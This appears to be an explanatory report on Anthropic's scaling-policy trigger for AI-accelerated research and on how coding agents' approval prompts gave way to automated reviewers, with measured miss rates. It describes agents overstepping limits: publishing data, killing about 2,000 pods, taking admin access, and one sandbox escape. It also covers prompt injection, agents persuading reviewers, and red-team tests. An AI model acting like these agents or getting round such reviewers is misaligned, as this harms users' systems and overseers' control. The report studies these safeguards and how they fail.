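The survey is only indirect evidence about agents, because it covered privacy and biased data and dates from before startups sold products that could delete a customer's database. The firms that replied may also have cared more about ethics than those that did not, although Bessen and colleagues tried to correct for differences in age and location. The survey does show why a written rule is weaker evidence than an enforced one. A startup may have a policy of giving agents only the access they need, yet never have refused a customer who wanted to give them more.

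### A threshold that expectations can trigger

Unlike a pitch, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can trigger extra precautions because of expected progress. The policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities or developments and describes what the company plans to do once it reaches one. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways of meeting it.

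The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In early November 2026, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to doing so.

The second is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings the progress that would take two years at a baseline pace. The baseline has two parts, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so doubling the pace just by hiring more people and buying more computers would not meet the threshold. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration if it continues.

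Doubling researchers' productivity may not make models improve twice as fast, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for a model to train.

Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report in February to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, to redactions, and to how the company reviews such reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's argument in the February report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. The policy's test of pace covers that case, because a company can meet it while still employing researchers.

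The policy applies the second test when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, and the word "expect" makes the test a bet on better models. A benchmark shows that models are improving faster only after the research behind them is finished, so a precaution triggered by the benchmark comes too late to cover that research.

A startup could use the same kind of trigger. In the online shop example, the sandbox had a net cost of $150 a day with the old model but a net saving of $300 a day with the busier new one. A startup that waits until it observes the higher loss and then takes 30 days to build the sandbox forgoes $9,000, while one that builds it 30 days too early wastes $4,500. With these figures, acting on the forecast is cheaper unless the new model is likely to be more than two months late.

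The extra precautions in Anthropic's policy are mostly forms of supervision. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. The August report covers containment, with sections on sandboxing in training, testing and the company's internal use of its models.

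These plans cover Anthropic's own research. They do not change what Claude Code may do on a customer's computer, and a startup that pays to use Claude has no equivalent duty when its own agents become more capable. Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The race models predict this kind of reluctance.

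### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States first files a registration statement, called an S-1, which must describe its main risks. Investors can sue over serious omissions. Anthropic's S-1 spends 90 pages on risks, including the possibility that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Founders don't have to write a comparable section when they pitch to a venture fund.

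Anthropic changed its account of the research threshold twice in about two weeks. In its original filing on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner recounts that in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company admitted it had previously failed to notice one in time and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

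A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

The admission about missed acceleration explains much of the reliance on forecasts. A company that noticed one change only afterwards has good reason not to wait for the data a second time. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". It also warned that, as Claude speeds up Anthropic's work, the company could lose sight of some processes, which might become difficult for any group of people to understand and control.

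But investors could also take the announcement as good news, since a company whose products will soon improve twice as fast sounds attractive to own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed. In Mowshowitz's view, the company also played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. So the filing is better evidence that Anthropic expects rapid progress than that it will accept delays because of it. Anthropic's only comment on the consequences in the November amendment was that it was "evaluating the implications".

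Outsiders cannot check the forecast either, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### METR's criticism of the August report

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and other internal data, and METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

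METR objected to how Anthropic's public report described the acceleration, which it put at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better.

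At 1.97 times the baseline pace, a year of work produces as much progress as 719 days at baseline. The threshold is 730 days, and the 11-day difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. "Less than 2" accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic did lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

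METR's estimate for October was also about twofold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so a year of work could be producing anything from 16 months to three years of baseline progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision depended on.

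A company can miss a failure for a long time even if it publishes detailed safety reports. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. It then revised one of its past risk ratings for the worse. A startup that promises investors "monitoring" could have a similar gap, and probably has no outside reviewer with access to its internal data.

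### Altman's two messages in September 2026

OpenAI has also encouraged startups while warning about the models they depend on. Sam Altman, who told founders in 2024 to assume that models would keep improving, gave the news site Axios two interviews four days apart. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compares them. In the second, Altman called this the best time in the world to start a company. Altman said that with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". Earlier in the year, Altman had also talked of wanting to fund founders who understand their users and cannot code at all.

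A founder who cannot code cannot judge most of the commands a coding agent asks permission to run. Approval prompts would therefore protect such a company very little, and it would depend heavily on the limits its suppliers build in. Altman gave the example of a person who sold software to 50 customers for about $500 a month each, or about $300,000 a year. If one fault cost every customer $20,000, the damage would be $1 million, more than three years of revenue. This is Shavell's problem of a firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes, and cheaper software creates more firms of that size.

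In the first interview, on 3 September, Altman said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that caution was extremely warranted. He suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

The Next Web interprets this as a promise to release models more slowly than their abilities would allow, but Altman's "I suspect" makes it closer to a forecast. The statement sets no threshold or date and names no outside reviewer, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. The Next Web also points out that the warning presents OpenAI as responsible after its own agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

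Altman's two statements are compatible, but together they make the bet on better models riskier for startups. If safety work determines when models are released, the next one may arrive later than its abilities alone would suggest. Suppose the online shop's supplier already lets today's agent take the 4,000 actions a day it had planned for the next model. The expected loss is $2,000 a day at the old error rate, compared with $1,000 for the better model. Each month that OpenAI spends on extra safety tests therefore leaves an expected loss $30,000 higher than it would have been with the new model. The supplier avoids this extra loss if it tests the new model before widening the agent's permissions.

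## What do coding agents do without asking, and how has that changed?

A coding agent's default settings are better evidence of how far its maker trusts it than a pitch or an interview, because they apply to every customer who doesn't change them. Three agents have well-documented defaults: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor that began as a startup's product. All three can now use an automated reviewer instead of asking a person. Claude Code does this by default, Cursor recommends it, and Codex still asks a person unless the user changes the setting.

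| Product and setting | What runs without asking a person | Where it runs | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 2.0 with its sandbox on (late 2025) | Commands that work inside the sandbox | A sandbox on the user's Mac, with no network | The user |
| Cursor Auto-review (recommended default since 29 May 2026) | Allowlisted actions, sandboxed commands, and whatever the reviewer allows | The sandbox where possible, otherwise the user's computer | An automated reviewer, then the user if the agent persists |
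| Cursor cloud agents | Everything | A separate machine | Nobody |
| Claude Code's original default | Reading files and a few harmless commands | The user's computer | The user |
| Claude Code auto mode (default on most paid individual and team plans since 14 August 2026) | Reading files, and whatever the reviewer allows | The user's computer, with an optional sandbox | An automated reviewer, then the user after repeated blocks |
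| Codex's default | Reading, editing and routine commands in the project folder | A sandbox with no network | The user |
| Codex Auto-review (optional since April 2026) | The same, plus whatever the reviewer allows | The same sandbox, which approved actions may leave | An automated reviewer |

### Cursor

Cursor used to rely on allowlists of commands the agent could run without asking, and users filled them with programs that can do almost anything. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* cites `zsh`, which runs any command passed to it, and `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them. On Macs, version 2.0 therefore let the agent run commands in a sandbox without asking. Sandboxed commands could change files in the project folder and a temporary folder and read most other files, but they could not use the network. Anything more needed the user's approval, and cautious users could still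 choose the "Ask Every Time" setting.

Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users on 22 May 2026, according to its *Run Modes*. New users can get the same behaviour by choosing the allowlist setting with an empty list, but they have to know that an empty list produces a prompt for everything. A week later, Cursor released Auto-review and made it the recommended default.

Auto-review lets actions on the allowlist run at once. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and everything else goes to an automated reviewer. At the online shop, the agent could edit the billing code and run the tests without anyone checking. Its command to delete duplicate customer records would go to the reviewer because it has to reach a database on another machine. If the reviewer blocks the command, the agent can look for another approach, or Cursor can show the engineer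 a prompt if the agent still proposes the deletion. The reviewer runs on small models, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Anthropic's Haiku as a substitute.

The sandbox has become more permissive about network access. Version 2.0 blocked it entirely, while the current default allows connections to dozens of sites that programmers download software from, including GitHub. This avoids many permission prompts, since fixing a bug routinely involves installing a software package. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so an attacker could use one to receive stolen data.

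That matters more because Cursor's agent can, by default, read files outside the project without approval. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask first, and administrators at large customers can require it for all their users. This tightens the safeguard, but only when a user or administrator turns it on.

Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on its own dedicated machine. The separate machine protects the engineer's laptop, but it doesn't protect the shop's database if the engineer has given the agent access to it.

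### Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic added auto mode as an option in March 2026. On 7 August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In late October Anthropic extended the default to most other Claude apps on those plans. Large companies on the Enterprise plan and developers who pay for each use kept the prompts at first, to give administrators time to review the change. Version 2.1.283 removed most of the difference between these groups and other users by making auto mode the built-in starting mode for anyone who uses Claude Code interactively in a terminal or in the editor VS Code, according to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

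Unlike the other two products, Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Anthropic's documentation does not list any isolation as necessary for auto mode and describes a sandbox as an additional layer.

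The difference matters when a command's danger is hidden. Suppose one of the shop's test scripts empties the customer table before each run, and someone has mistakenly pointed it at the live database. In Codex's default sandbox, the script fails because it cannot reach the network. In Claude Code without a sandbox, the reviewer has to notice the problem before the script runs. If the agent openly asks to delete records, all three products depend on whoever approves or denies the request, because an approved action can run outside the sandbox.

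Anthropic has given its reviewer a growing list of actions to block. In the September 2026 edition of *Choose a permission mode*, the list includes changing live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Later versions of Claude Code added to the list disabling automated tests and launching another agent with neither approval nor a sandbox. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The list only guides a model's judgement, but by expanding it Anthropic restricted the agent more in some ways during the same months that it was removing prompts.

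Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working when it might otherwise stop to ask what the user wants. An engineer who switches to auto mode to avoid approving test runs may therefore get fewer questions about the task itself, such as whether a duplicate row is a mistake or a second purchase.

Anthropic makes it easy to switch to auto mode. Since version 2.1.247, many prompts for shell commands have included an option that approves the command and turns on auto mode for the rest of the session. When the agent presents a plan, the first menu option usually approves the plan and turns on auto mode. But Anthropic does not let a project's own settings file turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so code downloaded from a stranger cannot turn off the prompts that way.

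Smaller changes have both loosened and tightened the limits on agents. In September, Claude Code asked before deleting critical folders even in bypass mode, but users can now turn that prompt off. Anthropic has also added optional settings that stop the agent from reading or writing outside its working folders, much like Cursor's October option.

### Codex

The first command-line version of Codex was as cautious as early Claude Code. According to FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes*, by default it could read files but needed approval for every edit and command. OpenAI later moved edits and routine commands into a sandbox, where they need no approval.

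In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which it describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent stays in the same sandbox with the same limits, but a second agent, rather than a person, reviews its requests to go beyond them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and would not have needed approval anyway. Without Auto-review, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only 3 actions reached a person.

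OpenAI has not made Auto-review the default for customers. The Chinese edition of its documentation, *权限* ("Permissions"), recommends starting with "Ask for approval", in which the agent works in the project folder and a person decides any request to go beyond it. Desktop app users must first enable Auto-review in the settings, which adds it to a menu, and then select it there. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of OpenAI's announcements, lists no change to this default between 27 October and 18 November. Inside OpenAI, however, Auto-review already accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed by April.

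Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a programmer's blog post from August, reports that OpenAI retired "untrusted", Codex's strictest approval policy, but also tightened the Linux sandbox, which now blocks access to a file when it cannot determine whether the rules allow it. In November, Releasebot recorded a fix for a bug that had caused some of Codex's secondary tasks to lose their sandbox restrictions. Before that fix, users who relied on the default sandbox could have had less protection than the settings page suggested.

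Elsewhere, the automated reviewer has remained optional. Users have to select the one that GitHub (2026) released for its Copilot agent on 26 October. It approves clearly safe requests and sends all others to the user.

### What people did with the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify the change by pointing to how people responded when agents asked for permission. Anthropic's reported approval rate for these prompts had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026. People may have been reading less carefully, the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands, or the users who rejected the most prompts may have switched to another mode. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

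Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent showed them. A plan is easier to disagree with than a test command, since there may be several good ways to fix a bug like double billing. But the contrast suggests that people pay much more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

Many users had also written rules that made the prompts almost meaningless. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without approval, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a one-line Python program can delete a folder or send its contents to a website. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users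 or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be 48%, which would be nearly everyone with a rule, or about 24%.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode would add a check to these sessions, which is a strong argument for offering it. But the new default did not automatically apply to them. Anthropic kept the starting modes that users had chosen, though it asked some of them once whether they wanted to change. A user who types the bypass option when starting a session also still gets bypass mode.

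The default therefore mostly affected people who had left the prompts on. It replaced the judgement of those who read the prompts carefully with a model's. It probably tightened oversight for those with broad rules such as "allow any Python command", because auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the commands to the reviewer.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One employee's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself in its most permissive mode. People who build these agents presumably understood the risk better than most customers, but they still found the prompts too annoying to keep.

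### Code that nobody else reviews

A person who ignores the prompts may still read the finished code, but that catches different problems. It would reveal a wrong discount in the shop's billing system, but not a customer list the agent uploaded while working. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

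Much agent-written code isn't reviewed by a second person either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that projects on GitHub had accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026, excluding the smallest personal projects. In 44.3% of cases, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub. The margin of error is about six percentage points.

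The results differed widely between products. People had reviewed 87.5% of the changes from Cursor, 38.7% of those from Codex and 33.3% of those from Claude Code. The typical accepted change went in after 11 minutes for Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor. The sample averaged fewer than 40 changes per agent, so the exact ranking means little. Amplifying's counting method may also exaggerate the gaps. If an agent works through a developer's own account, the developer counts as the author, so their own reading of the change does not count as a review, however careful it is. The data also excludes private company code, where the rules may be stricter.

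These figures are from before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so they cannot show how that change affected reviews. They do show that a later human check was often already missing.

A recorded review can also be quick. According to Versolexis, Cherny told Y Combinator that his personal instructions for Claude were two lines long. Claude was to set each change to merge automatically once a colleague accepted it, and to post the change in a team channel where someone could "stamp" it. Claude Code's automated reviewer now blocks the agent from merging a change that no person has approved, but this doesn't ensure that the person reviewed the change carefully.

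### Did better models drive the changes?

The firms argue for fewer prompts mainly because frequent prompts can weaken oversight and interrupt work, not because their agents have stopped making mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users who are prompted too often may turn off all the limits, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. They add that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes". Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* likewise promises longer work with fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers who adopted auto mode, those who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. The mode itself may account for less than that, because the keenest users may be the quickest to turn it on.

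Approval fatigue explains why firms wanted fewer prompts, but not why they replaced the person with a model. A sandbox also removes prompts, and Cursor first responded to broad allowlists by building one. But useful work often has to leave the sandbox, as 720 of OpenAI's 10,000 actions did. Those requests still need a decision, and a model can make it only if it can recognise a dangerous request. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at both spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. Progress in models therefore probably made the automated reviewer practical, but the firms had already seen that progress.

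Claude Code's requirements for auto mode fit that account. On Anthropic's own service, auto mode works with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, and with the Fable models, but not with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku. Anthropic does not give the reason, which may be technical, but someone using a weaker model still gets permission prompts. A firm that set permissions for the model it expected in six months would have removed the prompts for everyone.

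Approval prompts also become more disruptive as models improve. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, an overnight job of 1,000 actions would stop for approval 72 times if a person had to decide every request. With Auto-review, only about one in three such jobs would stop. Stopping hardly mattered when agents could work alone for only a few minutes, but an agent that can work all night is of little use if it stops to ask about a download after everyone has gone to bed. When Anthropic changed the default, it argued that auto mode makes models built for long tasks, such as Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours.

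Anthropic released its reviewer in March, OpenAI in late April, and Cursor at the end of May, under the same name as OpenAI's. Rivalry may have affected the timing, but the three firms might also have reached the same solution independently because their customers were equally impatient. None of them mentions a competitor as its reason.

The clearest case of a developer citing better models is a change to what users see rather than to what the agent may do. Claude Code replaced its list of files read with a one-line summary, which Cherny thought was possible only because the model was reading the wrong files less often.

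The agent had not needed permission to read those files before, so hiding the list removed no approval step. But the list had given users a chance to notice a mistake and stop the agent. One of the interviewers described watching the details scroll past and pressing Escape when the agent went wrong. An earlier attempt to hide shell command output had lasted one day inside Anthropic before employees revolted. The team tested hiding the file reads internally for a month before releasing the change. It kept revising the setting that restores the details because people on GitHub were still unhappy with it.

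Better models gave Cherny's team a reason to show users less, but the team partly reversed the change after users objected. The fuller display is an optional setting, so users who don't turn it on still see the shorter one.

In February 2026, Cherny expected plan mode to last another month, but it was still in Claude Code's documentation in late 2026. It had also become a firmer safeguard than the one-sentence instruction he described. By September, Claude Code itself blocked edits until the user approved the plan, except in sessions where bypass mode was available. If Anthropic had removed plan mode on Cherny's schedule, users would have lost the checkpoint at which they most often say no.

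OpenAI's staff have been more explicit about where permissions should go. In April, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that developers should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees". They said this was not yet possible and called Auto-review a compromise. In a footnote, they added that the "far future" they had in mind might come as soon as late 2026. They design the permissions, and their expectation of rapid progress may well influence what they build next. It has not yet changed Codex's default, which still keeps the agent in the project folder and asks a person to approve anything beyond that.

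Giving agents the same permissions as employees would not mean running them in bypass mode. A new engineer at the online shop would probably get read-only access to the customer database and need a colleague's approval before changing live code. An agent with the same permissions could fix the double billing, but it would still have to ask someone else to delete the duplicate rows.

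## Do automated reviewers catch more than the people they replace?

In Anthropic's largest test, an automated reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. But the people were approving prompts in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic has also conceded that someone who checks every action carefully may lose protection by switching to the reviewer. Whether a startup gains from the switch depends on how closely its users read prompts now and on what its agent is likely to get wrong.

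### One command, from proposal to verdict

Suppose the online shop uses Claude Code in auto mode, and the agent writes a shell command to delete the duplicate customer rows. Claude Code first checks the command against its allow rules. File reads and text searches pass without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the engineer restore earlier versions of the code, and any actions allowed by narrow rules the engineer has written. The deletion matches none of these, so it goes to the reviewer.

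The reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most commands pass it. If the filter flags the deletion, the model gets the same text again and reasons about what the command would do and whether the engineer authorized it before deciding. Here it should block the deletion.

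The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. For example, it might list the duplicates for the engineer to check. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns the decision to the engineer. If the agent is running in a script with nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the run.

The reviewer receives the engineer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the engineer had already agreed to a deletion. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, since a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

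When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for. Even with the design Anthropic chose, the reviewer cannot check whether the command names the right rows if the shop's agent found the duplicates by querying the database.

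Anthropic describes three actions that the reviewer blocked inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

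The leak and the excessive access both began with a legitimate request, so a list of forbidden commands might not have stopped them. The reviewer had to compare each action with what the user wanted.

OpenAI and Cursor made different choices about what the reviewer judges and what it knows.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits | Actions that are not on the allowlist and cannot run in the sandbox |
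| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning | The action, the user's request and instructions, and any project files it opens |
| After a block | The agent tries another way, and the user decides after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The agent tries another way or asks, and Codex stops it after 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent tries another way, or Cursor asks the user |

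OpenAI's reviewer can check more of the facts than Anthropic's, but it also reads text that might mislead it. A user can approve one retry of a blocked action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again. Cursor's reviewer can open files because a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, as Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

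How much context an automated reviewer should have is still an open question. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by the AI safety testing firm Apollo Research, warns that a reviewer with too little context misses important details, but that too much makes it slower, more expensive and easier to manipulate.

### Misses and false alarms

In March 2026 Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The reviewer blocked about 40 of them (0.4%). Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and the reviewer missed about nine of those (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

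The miss rate depends partly on how many mistaken blocks a startup will accept. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through roughly ten more of every 100 dangerous ones. A startup protecting medical records might prefer the filter alone, but its users would face about 20 times as many mistaken blocks.

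In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Vague requests make this problem much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, so they never reached the reviewer. Of the actions the reviewer did judge, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of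 the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version of auto mode. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

OpenAI's published results look better, but they come from synthetic requests, which are easier to control. Trębacz and colleagues used them because dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's ordinary traffic. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also covered deletions and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the missed cases not serious enough to block.

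OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that people had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests people would allow, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches bad ones, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

Cursor's figures also mostly measure convenience. Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from staff sessions, plus synthetic dangerous ones, but don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed. They also ran the same cases repeatedly to find those with inconsistent verdicts, which usually meant the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

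People do not always agree on the right verdict either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers labelled 125 deliberately difficult agent actions by risk. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A firm that writes and labels its own test therefore has some freedom to decide what counts as a miss.

### The test against 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison with people in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

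The testers refused 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% for commands planted early in a session to about 5% for those planted after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

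Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the testers would have helped very little. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the reviewer caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Six is a small number, but these results give no sign that people are especially good at catching what the reviewer misses.

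The testers were not protecting their own systems, so the result may not apply to people who are. The online shop's engineer has a much stronger reason to read a prompt, because the engineer would have to explain a lost customer table to the owner.

The planted commands were also so blatant that almost anyone who read them carefully should have refused. The 13.6% therefore mainly measures how often testers paid attention, rather than how well people judge difficult cases. The automated reviewer is well suited to catching obvious dangers because it examines every command sent to it. It did far worse on the ambiguous tasks set by Ji and colleagues, but people might do badly on those too.

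Anthropic chose the commands and the kind of person to compare the reviewer with, and it had a product change to justify. That doesn't explain away a gap of 75 percentage points, but it does mean a startup should not assume its own engineers would catch only 13.6%.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

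This comparison covers work with real consequences, which the tester study lacked, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

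The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has more serious harm overall. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented, and the real ones might favour auto mode even more strongly than the percentages do.

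Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had worked. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find failures, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

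Anthropic commissioned the other firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review.

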